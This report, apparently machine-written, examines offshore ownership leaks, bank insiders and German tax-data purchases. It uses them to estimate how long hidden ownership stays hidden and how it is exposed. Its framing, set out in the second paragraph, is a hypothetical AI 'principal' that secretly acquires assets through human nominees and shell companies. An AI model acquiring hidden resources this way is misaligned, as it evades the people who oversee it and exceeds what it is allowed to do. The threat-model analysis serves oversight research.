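# What offshore data leaks show about how long hidden ownership lasts and how it is exposed

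## How offshore ownership is recorded and which records have leaked

An offshore entity is a company, trust or foundation in a jurisdiction where its owner does not live, often one with low taxes and little disclosure. People use such entities to hold bank accounts, houses, yachts, shares and art. The paperwork often names someone other than the beneficial owner, the person who actually owns or controls the asset. Since the early 2000s, employees and outsiders have repeatedly copied confidential files from banks, law firms and company agents and passed them to journalists or tax authorities. The best known of these leaks is the Panama Papers of 2016.

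Some accounts of AI risk suppose that an AI system could acquire money and property and hide them behind human nominees and shell companies, which are companies with no business of their own. An AI system has no legal personality, so the title deed and the bank account would have to be in someone else's name. This report calls an AI that directs assets in this way an AI principal. There is no series of such cases to measure, so an estimate of how long an AI principal's ownership could stay hidden, and what would expose it, has to start from the people who have hidden wealth by the same means.

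Leaks are the largest body of evidence on hidden offshore owners. Tax inspectors and courts mostly see owners they already suspect, whereas a leak contains most or all of a firm's files and so also exposes owners nobody suspected, often with dates. Joseph Stiglitz, the Nobel laureate in economics who briefly co-led Panama's inquiry into the Panama Papers, said the leak had moved the debate "from speculation to evidence". He was speaking to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), a nonprofit newsroom in Washington that has coordinated most of the reporting on these leaks. New transparency laws have not made leaks redundant. Medina (2026), in *Five years after the Pandora Papers, transparency laws lose their teeth*, reports that the reforms promised after the 2021 leak have fallen short in New York and elsewhere. But the evidence from leaks is uneven because it depends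 on which firms lost their files. ICIJ, for example, attributed the large number of politicians in the Pandora Papers to "the luck of the leak".

### From the owner to the bank

Most of the definitions in this paragraph follow the glossary to ICIJ's database of leaked records. A company is a legal person, so it can own a house or a bank account in its own name, while its shareholders own the company. A trust is an arrangement in which one person, the settlor, hands assets to a trustee, who holds title to them and administers them for the beneficiaries. A search for "the owner" of a trust can therefore turn up several people, and some beneficiaries do not know they are beneficiaries because neither the settlor nor the trustee has told them. A foundation, common in Liechtenstein and Panama, is a legal person without shareholders that serves much the same purpose as a trust.

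A nominee is a person or company that appears as director or shareholder on behalf of someone else. Nominee directors have no real authority over the company, and nominee shareholders have no real claim to its assets. A power of attorney authorises someone to act for the company, for a specific purpose or without limit, and can cover buying, borrowing and signing contracts. Investigators value these documents because they may name the person who runs the company when the register does not. A bearer share belongs to whoever holds the certificate, so the shareholder register need not name anyone. Many countries have banned bearer shares.

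As a typical example, suppose a factory owner in Argentina wants to hold an investment portfolio through a company in the British Virgin Islands (BVI). She begins with an adviser, perhaps a lawyer or her private bank, who acts as the intermediary between her and the firm that will create the company. The intermediary deals with her directly and keeps a client file with her name, passport, letters and usually some account of where the money came from. A single intermediary can bring the firm many clients. According to ICIJ, Minna Knus-Galán, a reporter at the Finnish public broadcaster Yle, found that Nordea, the biggest bank in the Nordic region, had worked with the Panamanian law firm Mossack Fonseca to establish hundreds of offshore companies. A client who came through Nordea would ordinarily have left records at both firms.

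The intermediary passes the order to a service provider, the law firm or registered agent that creates and administers the company. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, calls for both providers and banks to identify the beneficial owner and keep the record for at least five years after the relationship ends. ICIJ's *Pandora Papers* lists passports, bank statements, tax declarations, property contracts and due diligence questionnaires among the provider documents leaked in 2021. It also reports that providers did not always know who their customers were. Mossack Fonseca often relied on banks and other intermediaries to keep track of the real owners, so an investigator reading its file might find only the name of the factory owner's adviser.

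Even a provider that knows the owner may be slow to alert the authorities. ICIJ read 109 reports of suspicious activity that one Panamanian provider, Alemán, Cordero, Galindo & Lee (Alcogal), had filed with the authorities. The firm filed 87 of them only after authorities or journalists had publicly linked the client to alleged wrongdoing.

A company registry may not reveal who ultimately owns a company. ICIJ's *Inside Cyprus Confidential* reports that the Cypriot registry names a company's officers for free but charges for the names of its shareholders, and a shareholder may be another shell company in another secrecy jurisdiction. In the BVI, a 2017 law requires providers to report the real owners to the authorities, who keep the names in a search system closed to the public. According to ICIJ, a significant share of the ownership information in the Pandora Papers came from reports that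 providers had generated for this system, so the law matters for any estimate based on that leak.

If the factory owner wants her name off the register, the provider supplies a nominee director, often one of its own employees. The nominee may never meet her, but the provider's file tends to contain papers that connect the two, such as a power of attorney or the emails in which she gives instructions. In Cyprus, for example, several firms shared this work. Cypcodirect, which a former partner of the accounting firm PwC founded in 2007, set up shell companies and had its employees act as nominee directors, while PwC's Cyprus arm audited accounts. According to ICIJ's *What is the Cyprus Confidential investigation?*, the two controlled more than 250 shell companies between them. Auditors and accountants may therefore also know who the owner is. Accountants and directors prepare Cypriot companies'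 yearly financial statements and send them to the registry. These statements contain details of beneficial owners, and ICIJ was able to search 1,100 sets of accounts that identified them.

Last, the company needs a bank account. The account is in the company's name, but the bank asks who ultimately owns or controls the company and keeps the answer in the application and its "know your customer" file. The bank also has a record of payments in and out, which the provider may hold only in part. Many banks now report some of this information every year to the tax authorities in foreign customers' home countries under the Common Reporting Standard (CRS), an international system for sharing account information.

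A simple structure with one company and one account normally puts the factory owner's name in the files of an intermediary, a service provider and a bank, and quite possibly in those of an auditor and a government. Each is a record holder, meaning anyone who keeps a record that links an owner to an entity or account. The number of record holders matters more to an investigator than the number of entities. One Cypriot provider, MeritServus, served more than 210 companies and trusts that the Russian billionaire Roman Abramovich owned or controlled. ICIJ found 91 of the companies in the BVI and dozens more in the Isle of Man, Jersey and Aruba, yet MeritServus's files alone were enough to analyse his holdings in detail. The number of record holders can also grow over time. After the Panama Papers, many clients left Mossack Fonseca for other firms, and ICIJ later identified more than 500 of Mossack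 Fonseca's former BVI companies in the Pandora files.

### The main leaks

Here, a leak means that someone copied a record holder's files without authorisation and passed them to journalists or authorities. Employees copied the earliest bank files in the table below, but the source of most of the later leaks is anonymous. The sizes of the Bahamas, Paradise and Pandora leaks come from ICIJ's *Data Sources*, and the Panama figures come from Carvajal, Cabra and colleagues, who prepared that leak's data for publication. The years for the Cypriot files come from Wild's *What is Cyprus Confidential?* (2023), and the newest entry is based on Starkman's *About the China Capital investigation* (2026).

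| Leak | Made public | Whose records | Size | Years covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGT | February 2008 | LGT Treuhand, the trust company of a Liechtenstein bank | About 1,400 clients | To about 2002 |
| Offshore Leaks | April 2013 | Two service providers, Portcullis TrustNet and Commonwealth Trust Limited | 2.5 million files | To 2010 |
| Swiss Leaks | February 2015 | HSBC's private bank in Switzerland | Nearly 60,000 files on more than 100,000 clients | Mainly 1988–2007 |
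| Panama Papers | April 2016 | Mossack Fonseca | 11.5 million files on more than 210,000 companies | 1977–2015 |
| Bahamas Leaks | September 2016 | The Bahamas company registry | 1.3 million files on more than 175,000 entities | To early 2016 |
| Paradise Papers | November 2017 | The law firm Appleby, the provider Asiaciti Trust and registries in 19 jurisdictions | 13.4 million files | To 2014 (Appleby) and 2016 (registries) |
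| Pandora Papers | October 2021 | 14 service providers | 11.9 million files | Mostly 1996–2020 |
| Suisse Secrets | February 2022 | Credit Suisse | More than 18,000 accounts | 1940s to 2010s |
| Cyprus Confidential | November 2023 | Six Cypriot financial firms and a Latvian reseller of registry documents | 3.6 million files | 1995–2022, mostly from 2014 |
| China Capital | September 2026 | Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC) | 4.8 million records | Includes 2019 and the period after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine |

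The sizes are hard to compare because a file can be anything from a one-line email to a PDF of more than 10,000 pages, and the Credit Suisse figure counts accounts rather than files. A row can also cover more than one leak, so counting rows does not show how often record holders lose their files. ICIJ's *About the Cyprus Confidential investigation* describes seven separate leaks under that one name. The Pandora Papers cover 14 firms, but according to the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), half of the files came from two of them, Trident Trust (3.76 million) and Alcogal (2.19 million). Asiaciti, a Singapore-based provider, appears in both the Paradise and the Pandora rows. Its files may have leaked twice, or one set of copies may have travelled by two routes.

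The date in the second column is also not always the date on which secrecy ended. Exposure here means the point at which a named authority or the public can link the owner to the asset. French tax officials had the HSBC files years before newspapers wrote about them. Some of the Cypriot files had also been in the press before November 2023, because the Guardian had reported on the MeritServus records earlier that year.

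China Capital belongs in the table because it shows that even the world's largest bank can lose control of client records. It is much less useful for identifying owners whose hidden holdings can be dated, because the reporters used the ICBC records mainly to examine how the bank's London operations served Beijing's political aims and at times breached the bank's own sanctions and anti-money laundering policies.

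The leaked records cover a small part of the offshore industry. ICIJ notes that six of the Pandora Papers providers had acted as registered agents in the British Virgin Islands, where at least 101 firms did that work and more than 370,000 companies were active in March 2021.

### The Offshore Leaks Database

ICIJ publishes part of the leaked material in a free, searchable database, which researchers use more than any other source of this kind. It went online in June 2013 with just over 100,000 entities and now holds more than 810,000. ICIJ counts more than 750,000 names of people and companies behind them, including duplicates. The database draws on five of the leaks in the table (Offshore Leaks, Panama, Bahamas, Paradise and Pandora) and on none of the bank leaks. ICIJ announced in 2023 that it would add structured data from the Cypriot files, but the database's update log ends in May 2022.

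The data for each leak end in the last year shown in the table's final column, except for the Pandora records, which end in 2017, 2018 or 2020 depending on the provider. The database therefore cannot show who owns an entity today.

Roughly half of the 810,000 entities in ICIJ's Offshore Leaks Database come from company registries, not from the private files of providers. ICIJ's *How to use the Offshore Leaks Database* says the largest collection comes from the Paradise Papers, and most of that collection is registry data. ICIJ added about 245,000 entities from seven registries in that release and a further 175,000 from the Bahamas registry the year before. Registry entries often list directors but no beneficial owner, and some belong to ordinary local businesses, so the total is not a count of hidden owners brought to light. For the Pandora Papers, where the ownership information was unusually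 good, ICIJ identified about 29,000 beneficial owners from 11 providers, more than twice as many as in the Panama Papers.

The database is very useful for measuring time because many entries give the dates on which an entity was incorporated and on which the client closed it or the registry struck it off for unpaid fees. However, these dates describe the entity, and an owner may have bought in years after incorporation. Some of the Pandora files don't give the date on which a person became the owner. A struck-off company can also be restored once someone pays the fees. The database leaves out the emails, bank accounts and transactions that might settle such questions, and ICIJ warns that ownership information is often in correspondence, power-of-attorney letters and internal notes, where nobody can extract it systematically.

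Being named in a leak does not prove an offence. Families lawfully use offshore entities to plan inheritances, investors from several countries use them to pool money, and many owners declare them to their tax authorities where the law requires it. A name can also appear by accident, because provider files contain news articles, Wikipedia entries and background checks that staff collected on all sorts of people, and because different people share names. When ICIJ checked the politicians it had found in the Pandora files against public records, it discarded some as false matches. A study of how long ownership stays hidden has to include lawful owners, since the same nominees and confidential files conceal them, but it cannot treat everyone it covers as a criminal.

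### The steps of the estimate

The estimate starts with cases in which bank employees took client data, tax authorities bought it, or law firms and company agents lost it. It should also include cases that investigators and courts solved without a leak, because secrecy can fail in places other than a record holder's files. Cases with known dates can then be used to measure the hidden period, the time from the start of hidden ownership to its exposure. The history of leaks also gives a rough breach rate, the chance per year that one record holder's files are copied and reach someone who will use them.

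Both figures need correction because owners who never came to light are missing from every leak, and others stayed unidentified even after their records leaked. The report next covers what exposure led to for owners and their advisers, and then how hidden wealth moved in response to leaks and to automatic reporting under the CRS, since old rates may not hold for money that has moved. After that, it covers the case of an AI principal. The papers in a leaked file might point to the AI, or they might identify only the human whose passport is in the file. The defensible range for how long an AI's ownership would stay hidden depends heavily on which is more likely.

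## Bank employees who took client data

The oldest leak in the table began in 2002, when Heinrich Kieber, a technician on an office scanning project, copied the client files of LGT Treuhand in Liechtenstein. German police raided the firm's best-known client in February 2008. Hervé Falciani, at HSBC's private bank in Geneva, and Bradley Birkenfeld, at the Swiss bank UBS, exposed or helped to expose customers of much larger banks. Courts, prosecutors and a US Senate inquiry have produced enough evidence on all three men to trace how client data left a bank, who received it and how long it took anyone to act.

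### Heinrich Kieber and LGT

Kieber's job gave him access to every client file. New money-laundering rules required banks to find old client records quickly, and Müller (2008), in *Gesucht: Die Petze*, a profile for the German magazine Capital, describes a team of about 25 people who unstapled the papers and scanned them. Kieber joined the team in autumn 1999 through a contractor that paid 25 francs an hour. In a sworn statement in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Exhibit List, Hearing On Tax Haven Banks and U.S. Tax Compliance* (2008), he said that he started work at LGT Treuhand in October 2000. He had to make sure that no document went missing, especially those that recorded the beneficial owners, and later to read each page on screen to index it. The firm then had more than 3,500 active entities. He also had access to inactive ones, so the files he saw could include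 those of a client who had closed a foundation years earlier.

Copying the archive was harder than reading it, because LGT had locked the computers' storage drives and kept the backup tapes in a secure room. Müller, who saw a confidential appeal judgment, reports that Kieber admitted stealing tapes with the complete system and all its data, along with some original papers. According to a Bloomberg report forwarded to a mailing list by lyger (2008), *Liechtenstein's LGT Records Hold Data on 1,400 People*, 600 of the 1,400 clients were German. The foundations in the records had 4,527 beneficiaries, so a count of clients understates how many people such a leak can expose.

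Kieber's grievance was about his own legal troubles, not tax. In 1996 he had bought a flat in Barcelona with a cheque that bounced, and he was still wanted on an international arrest warrant when LGT hired him. *Kieber Sale of Liechtenstein Data Triggers Backlash* (Katz and Gallu, 2008) reports that a Liechtenstein court ordered him to pay 615,000 francs in damages in October 2001 and that prosecutors charged him with aggravated fraud in November 2002. He lost his job, and in January 2003 he wrote to Prince Hans-Adam II, whose family owns LGT, threatening to give the data to the German and US authorities. According to Müller, he demanded two passports in new names, a special prosecutor and a special panel of judges.

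LGT paid for his lawyer and a flat in Vaduz, and in return he handed back four data carriers, but he kept copies. In January 2004 an appeal court cut his four-year prison sentence to one year, suspended, and he disappeared.

In 2006 Kieber approached Germany's foreign intelligence service, which eventually bought data on LGT's German customers for about €4.2 million (Johannesen and Stolper, 2017, *The Deterrence Effect of Whistleblowing*). After months of secret investigation, the matter became public on 14 February 2008, when police raided Klaus Zumwinkel, then chief executive of the postal company Deutsche Post. Kieber's total earnings are unknown because he had other buyers. Inter Press Service counted eight Western countries that received the data, and Kieber hired an American lawyer to claim a share of the tax the United States recovered.

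Most of the owners found out after everyone else that their data had been taken. The German property developer Elmar Schulte sued LGT's former trust company after a German court convicted him of tax evasion. He argued that an earlier warning would have given him time to report himself and avoid a fine of more than €7 million. A court in Vaduz agreed and awarded him about the same amount in damages, though the company said it would appeal, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Tax cheat wins US$10m in damages from bank* (2010). At least one American client died before finding out. James Albright Marsh, a Florida builder, set up his first two Liechtenstein foundations in 1985 and died in 2006. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Tax Haven Banks and U.S. Tax Compliance* (2008) puts the assets of his four foundations at more than $49 million by 2007, and concludes that the US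 tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), apparently learned of them from Kieber's documents.

Kieber gave the Senate's investigators a nobler motive. He said he had confronted senior staff about files that pointed to corruption and sanctions-breaking, and that they told him it was none of his business. This seems not to have been his main motive, since every demand in his letter to the prince concerned his own legal troubles. His evidence was still useful, and the subcommittee's staff concluded that LGT's practices had in some instances led to tax evasion by US clients. By the time of the hearings he was living under a new name in a witness protection programme, and Liechtenstein had a warrant out for him.

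### Hervé Falciani and HSBC

Falciani was a computer analyst at HSBC's private bank in Geneva. The bank kept clients' personal details separate from their asset records, but he had access to both and could join them with simple searches, according to LawInside's *Arrêt Falciani*, a legal summary of the judgment against him. The Office of the Attorney General of Switzerland accused him, in *Data Theft at HSBC Private Bank in Geneva* (2014), of copying data onto his own devices from October 2006 to December 2008 and combining it into complete client profiles. He obtained data on more than 120,000 clients.

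In February 2008 he travelled to Lebanon with a colleague and, using a false name, tried to sell the data to several banks. None bought it. The Swiss Bankers Association reported the attempt, and prosecutors opened a case in May but did not identify him until December. Police questioned him and let him go home for the night, and he fled to France.

According to the prosecutors, Falciani also passed data to French tax investigators and other foreign authorities. In August 2009 Eric Woerth, the French budget minister, announced that his ministry had a list of 3,000 French taxpayers with €3 billion in Swiss accounts, but he did not say where it came from. French media reported a data theft at HSBC that December, and a few days later Falciani identified himself on television as the source. Many of the names became public only in February 2015, when ICIJ published Swiss Leaks.

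That November the Swiss Federal Criminal Court sentenced Falciani to five years in prison in his absence. The judges concluded that he had acted out of greed. He had never reported any failings to his employer, and he had made false business cards and a website to promote what he was selling. He told a Swiss newspaper it was "ridiculous" that the court did not recognise him as a whistleblower, as Swissinfo's *Falciani lands five-year jail sentence* reports.

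Falciani's trip to Lebanon is strong evidence that he wanted money in early 2008, but his reasons for going to the French are less clear. The prosecutors alleged a profit motive "at least in the initial phase in Lebanon", which leaves his later motive open. The judgment was also narrower than the headlines suggested. The judges acquitted him of data theft because the bank had not given the data special technical protection. They convicted him only of attempted economic espionage, because they did not find it proven that he had given any foreign body access to the data. That finding is hard to reconcile with the French government's possession of the list, and it leaves no proven payment to compare with Kieber's €4.2 million. Falciani spent 170 days in detention in Spain, according to Loop PNG, before a Spanish court refused to extradite him in May 2013.

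### Bradley Birkenfeld and UBS

Birkenfeld was a private banker at UBS in Geneva who dealt personally with wealthy American clients, including the California property developer Igor Olenicoff. He left in 2005 after complaining about an internal policy document that banned the sales practices the bank expected of its staff. He feared the document would let UBS blame its bankers if the practices came to light. In 2007 he went to the US Department of Justice, and later to the Senate and the IRS, with internal documents and a detailed account of how UBS served undeclared American accounts.

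Birkenfeld could hope for a reward, since US law entitled informants to a share of the tax recovered using their information. But he had also taken part in the evasion. US authorities arrested him in May 2008, and he pleaded guilty the next month to conspiring to defraud the IRS. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the charge concerned $7.2 million in tax on $200 million that a client, Olenicoff, had hidden in Switzerland and Liechtenstein. Prosecutors said Birkenfeld had not been open with them about his dealings with Olenicoff. A federal judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison in August 2009, and he served about two and a half years. In September 2012, weeks after his release, the IRS awarded him $104 million, more than 15 times what Germany had paid Kieber.

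Birkenfeld provided a different kind of evidence from Kieber and Falciani. He explained how the business worked and gave prosecutors grounds to pursue UBS, but he probably did not bring a full client list. On 30 June 2008, about a year after he first approached the Justice Department, the US government still had to ask a court in Florida for permission to demand from UBS the names of all its American clients with undeclared Swiss accounts. UBS then supplied most of the names under legal pressure.

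### From copying to exposure

| Case | Data or knowledge left the bank | A foreign authority received it | The public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kieber, LGT | 2002 | 2006 or soon after | February 2008 |
| Falciani, HSBC | October 2006 to December 2008 | 2008 or early 2009 | August 2009 (the French list), February 2015 (Swiss Leaks) |
| Birkenfeld, UBS | By 2005 | 2007 | May 2008 |

The data took up to about four years to reach an authority. The public learned of the affair about two and a half years after data first left the bank in Birkenfeld's case, nearly three years after in Falciani's and five to six years after in Kieber's. Most of the delay in Kieber's case came before any government was involved, while he was bargaining with LGT and then lying low. The HSBC data reached France quickly but then took about six years to reach the press in bulk. An HSBC client's ownership could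 therefore stay hidden until 2009 or until 2015, depending on which country's tax office had an interest in that client and whether it obtained the list.

A bank may know that client data is missing long before the clients do, as in the case of Rudolf Elmer, chief operating officer of the Swiss bank Julius Baer's subsidiary in the Cayman Islands. In 2002 the bank suspected that data had gone missing, gave staff lie-detector tests and dismissed him. The website WikiLeaks published some of the records in 2008. There is no record of any payment to Elmer. After years of litigation, Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that Swiss bank secrecy had not bound him, because his contract was with the Cayman company.

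A long delay also leaves investigators with old evidence. LGT said that the authorities had received no data later than 2002, so the 2008 raids could reach people who were clients in 2002 but not those who had joined since. An owner's chance of exposure depends on being in the files when someone copies them, and exposure may still come years after that.

These figures probably overrepresent successful leaks, because an employee who copies files and finds no one to take them leaves no case to study. If Kieber had returned every copy in 2003, LGT's clients would have stayed hidden and outsiders might never have heard of the theft. Nobody knows how many banks have settled such matters quietly. Two to six years between copying and exposure is a fair estimate for the known cases, but it doesn't account for copies that never surfaced.

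All four men had access to the bank from the inside. Kieber and Falciani worked with its computer systems, Birkenfeld dealt with its customers, and Elmer ran a subsidiary's operations. Kieber, Birkenfeld and Elmer had fallen out with their employers or with the authorities before they went to outsiders, and Kieber and Falciani tried to sell the data. But motives vary too much for a bank, or anyone estimating its breach rate, to use them to predict who will copy files. *Ex-Credit Suisse worker guilty of data theft* (Dissent, 2011) reports that a Credit Suisse employee who later sold data to German officials said he had started "to kill time, out of passion and historical interest". The number of people with access is probably a better guide to the risk than their apparent loyalty. LGT raised that number when it hired more than 20 people to digitise the files that named its clients.

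### Which cases count as insider leaks

In an insider leak, the person who copied the files had access to them through their job. Kieber and Falciani both fit this definition, whether they are called thieves or whistleblowers. The label can determine whether a leaker is imprisoned or rewarded, but it doesn't change how exposed the owners named in the files are. Anyone counting leaks can record the alleged motive separately and leave it open where the evidence conflicts, as it does for Falciani's dealings with France.

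It matters more who started the copying. If a government recruits an employee to take files, the case reflects that government's effort as well as the bank's weakness, so it isn't an ordinary breach. The LGT leak counts as an ordinary breach because German courts found that Kieber had offered the data on his own initiative and that nothing showed the intelligence service had ordered or coordinated the theft. The European Court of Human Rights' *K.S. and M.S. v. Germany* (2016) recounts this finding, which came after a couple named in the data challenged the search of their home.

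It is doubtful whether the UBS case counts as a leak. Birkenfeld, an insider, passed on internal documents, but most of the bank's American clients lost their secrecy because the US government forced UBS to name them. An older case from the Cayman Islands is even less like a leak. In the mid-1990s US authorities arrested John Mathewson, who owned a bank there with about 2,000 clients, and he agreed to help them investigate his customers. An insider was essential in both cases, but most of the names came out under the pressure of a prosecution. When calculating a breach rate, it is safer to exclude both cases and count their clients among the owners whom investigators found by other means.

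The HSBC data should count as one breach, despite the repeated news coverage. Johannesen and Stolper searched the front pages of the Neue Zürcher Zeitung, a Swiss newspaper, from January 2008 to October 2016 and found 13 articles about new leaks or significant new releases of old ones, several of them about HSBC. Counting each article as a separate breach would overstate how often banks lose their files. It would also date the HSBC loss to 2009 or 2015, although Falciani had begun copying the data in 2006.

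## Tax authorities that buy stolen client data

Germany's foreign intelligence service bought Kieber's data in one secret deal. North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state, began buying stolen client data regularly in 2010. German states collect income tax themselves, so a list of undeclared Swiss accounts is worth money to a state finance ministry. Bethmann and Kvasnicka (2026), in *International tax evasion, state purchases of confidential bank data and voluntary disclosures*, count ten datasets on Swiss bank customers that the state bought between 2010 and 2014. Those ten and one dataset from Luxembourg cost €19.4 million in total.

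### How a purchase works

A seller or go-between typically offers a small sample first, and tax investigators check the names and balances against their own files. If the people in the sample have not declared their accounts, officials can estimate what the whole set would bring in and negotiate a price. The first dataset, in February 2010, contained the names and balances of German customers of a Swiss bank. It cost €2.5 million, according to *Voluntary Disclosure of Evaded Taxes* (Langenmayr, 2014), and the federal government paid part of the price.

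The state that buys the data then shares it with other German states. In *Entwicklungen von Steuerfahndungen aufgrund von angekauften Datenleaks III*, Schlüsselburg and Kollatz (2026), two members of Berlin's parliament, asked the city's government who pays for it. Its finance department answered that the buying state may ask the federal government and the other states to contribute, usually under a formula based on tax revenue and population, but each decides for itself whether to contribute. A state that pays nothing can still benefit, as Berlin did when it received 610 tax cases from the Panama Papers and other leaks.

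Tax offices compare the data with people's returns and can use a mismatch to seek a search warrant or open a criminal case. Until they do, an owner can still escape prosecution by reporting the undeclared assets (voluntary disclosure). According to the law firm Heuking's *Purchase of tax data* (2025), this works only if the authorities have not yet discovered the offence, the report covers every offence of the same type that can still be prosecuted, and the taxpayer promptly pays the tax with interest. When news of a purchase breaks, owners therefore have to decide quickly whether to disclose, usually without knowing if their names are in the data.

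North Rhine-Westphalia generally did not announce its purchases, so Bethmann and Kvasnicka dated them from the first press report.

| First press report | Bank named in the press |
|---|---|
| 4 February 2010 | Credit Suisse |
| 9 June 2010 | None |
| 24 June 2010 | None |
| 17 October 2010 | Julius Baer |
| 13 July 2012 | Coutts |
| 8 August 2012 | UBS and an unidentified bank |
| 22 August 2012 | Julius Baer |
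| 16 April 2013 | Credit Suisse, Clariden Leu and Neue Aargauer Bank |
| 12 January 2014 | Leumi |
| 20 December 2014 | None |

The total of ten may be slightly too high. According to the headline of the article that Bethmann and Kvasnicka cite for 9 June 2010, the buyers were the federal government and Lower Saxony. The headline for 24 June is about Spain's pursuit of tax evaders.

### Three sellers and their sentences

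Sina Lapour, a Credit Suisse employee, said he began collecting client data to kill time. An Austrian acquaintance sold the data to North Rhine-Westphalia for €2.5 million and died in a Swiss jail in 2010. In December 2011 Switzerland's Federal Criminal Court gave Lapour a two-year suspended sentence.

Lutz Otte, a German computer specialist at Julius Baer, also used a go-between, a retired German tax inspector. The state paid €1.1 million for his data. In August 2013 the same court sentenced Otte to three years in prison, part of it suspended.

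The third man, whom the press called René S., worked at UBS from 2005 to 2012. Swissinfo's *Former UBS banker loses appeal over selling data to Germany* reports that the Swiss authorities accused him of selling at least 233 sets of client data to North Rhine-Westphalia in 2012 for about €1.45 million, at most roughly €6,200 per client. He apparently spent the money on a flat in Mallorca, which he later sold. He denied wrongdoing, but in 2019 the court convicted him of spying and money laundering and sentenced him to 40 months, and he lost two appeals.

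By then Swiss courts had convicted at least five former bank employees since 2011 for selling client data to Germany and France. German authorities alone had made about ten purchases, so some sellers probably escaped punishment. If so, court records cover only some of the breaches and omit the sellers who were best at avoiding detection.

### Whether a tax office may use stolen data

Switzerland also treated the buyers as suspects, and in 2012 it sought the arrest of three German tax officials. finews.ch's *Bundesanwaltschaft beendet Verfahren gegen NRW-Finanzbeamte* (2026) reports that Norbert Walter-Borjans, North Rhine-Westphalia's former finance minister, announced in July 2026 that Swiss federal prosecutors had ended their proceedings against the state's finance officials.

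Critics in Germany objected that a state that pays for stolen data rewards a crime and encourages more theft, and that the police should not search someone's home on the basis of such data. Defenders of the purchases replied that the owners owed the tax anyway and that a private person, not the state, had committed the theft.

In November 2010 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that investigators could use the LGT data to establish the initial suspicion needed for a search, even if officials had broken the law to get it. In 2016 the European Court of Human Rights found that the search of the home of the couple named in the data had not violated their rights.

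In 2014, the constitutional court of Rhineland-Palatinate, another state that had bought Swiss data, allowed the use of the data. But it warned that if purchases increased greatly and so gave thieves an incentive, the thefts might one day be attributable to the state. Investigators can therefore rely on data that someone offers them unprompted, but the courts have not approved a theft that the state commissions.

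### What the purchases brought in

The state's finance ministry said voluntary disclosures of offshore wealth brought in about €1.2 billion in extra tax from 2010 to 2015. Some owners would have come forward anyway, so the figure overstates what the purchases achieved. Bethmann and Kvasnicka tried to separate these owners from those who came forward because of the purchases.

They used a count that the ministry had ordered after the first purchase, when it noticed a rush of confessions. Tax offices recorded how many residents of the state disclosed money in Swiss banks each month. The total from January 2010 to November 2015 was 22,487. The monthly number peaked in early 2010, stayed low through 2011 and the first half of 2012, with none in November 2011, and climbed again from 2013.

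Bethmann and Kvasnicka then estimated how the count changed around each press report of a purchase. In their main specification, with *t* as the month, the equation is:

log(disclosures in month *t* + 1) = constant + year effect + γ₁*t* + γ₂*t*² + Σ β*ⱼ* × purchase*ₜ₋ⱼ* + error

The purchase variable equals one if the press reported a purchase *j* months before month *t*, where *j* runs from −1 to 5. The year effects and the two trend terms account for slower changes, such as a general shift in attitudes to tax. Each β measures how far disclosures departed from that background. If the purchases came as a surprise, the β for *j* = −1, the month before the news, should be near zero. The estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

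Disclosures were 254% higher than expected in the first month after the news and 212% higher in the second. They were still more than double the expected level in the fourth month, and the effect had faded by the fifth. The timing supports the view that the news caused the increase. When the news broke early in a month, disclosures rose that month, but when two weeks or less remained, they did not. German Google searches for *Selbstanzeige* (voluntary disclosure) rose sooner and fell back faster than disclosures did. Owners also reacted sooner when the press had named specific banks.

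Together, the estimates attribute 11,298 disclosures to the purchases, about half the total. At the ministry's average of €51,000 in tax per disclosure, those would have brought in €576 million, roughly 30 times what the state paid for the data.

This is the best available estimate, but it rests on one state's monthly totals. Because North Rhine-Westphalia shared its data, there was no unaffected German state to compare it with. Other events could also have frightened owners. For example, the purchase that the press reported in April 2013 coincided with the publication of Offshore Leaks and with news that Uli Hoeneß, president of the football club Bayern Munich, was under investigation over a secret Swiss account. Bethmann and Kvasnicka controlled for the November 2012 collapse of a German-Swiss treaty that would have let owners settle their tax anonymously. The collapse seems to have raised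 disclosures too, but the effect of the purchases remained.

The estimate is also lowered by leaving out tax from people whom investigators caught directly, disclosures in other states, and any lasting fear of being caught that the trend terms absorbed. Even if the true gain were a quarter of €576 million, the purchases would have brought in several times what they cost.

Langenmayr's estimate of the revenue gained from the first purchase alone is much larger in the published paper than in her 2014 draft. The draft compared revenue from self-reported income tax, which includes tax from voluntary disclosures, with revenue from a tax that German banks withhold on capital income. It estimated a gain of €468 million for Germany over a year, or about €19,100 per disclosure. According to Bethmann and Kvasnicka, the 2017 published version used payroll tax as the comparison and found an average gain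 of €690 million per state, or more than €11 billion across the 16 states.

That total is hard to believe, because Germany's entire revenue from self-reported income tax rose by only €4.7 billion from 2009 to 2010. Bethmann and Kvasnicka point out that this revenue tends to grow faster than payroll tax in an economic recovery, and 2010 was a recovery year. Two tax changes also held payroll tax down that year. In the comparison, both effects would look like results of the stolen data. The monthly count avoids this problem because it measures disclosures directly.

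The number of voluntary disclosures matters more than the revenue for estimating how long ownership stays hidden. One state received an average of about 1,100 disclosures per purchase, whereas the UBS employee's conviction concerned 233 sets of client data. The datasets varied in size, but a purchase probably led many owners to come forward whose names the state never bought. Their ownership was then known to the tax office but still hidden from the public, which does not learn who has made a voluntary disclosure.

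### The purchase of December 2025

On 11 December 2025 North Rhine-Westphalia announced that it had bought more data, this time files from service providers instead of banks. *Tax evasion* (2025), the law firm ADVANT Beiten's summary of the official statement, says a whistleblower sold the state's financial crime office more than a terabyte of data from providers with offices in Cyprus, Panama, Mauritius, Singapore, Hong Kong, the Cayman Islands and the United Arab Emirates. The files cover companies around the world and their beneficial owners, and the office planned to share them with other German states and foreign partners.

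Provider files take more work than a bank's client list because investigators first have to pick out the German owners. The office has about 1,200 investigators and uses AI to analyse such data, according to PwC's *Digitalisierung & KI verändern die Steuerfahndung* (2025). Even so, Berlin told Schlüsselburg and Kollatz in June 2026 that it had received nothing from the purchase, did not know when it would, and had not been asked to pay.

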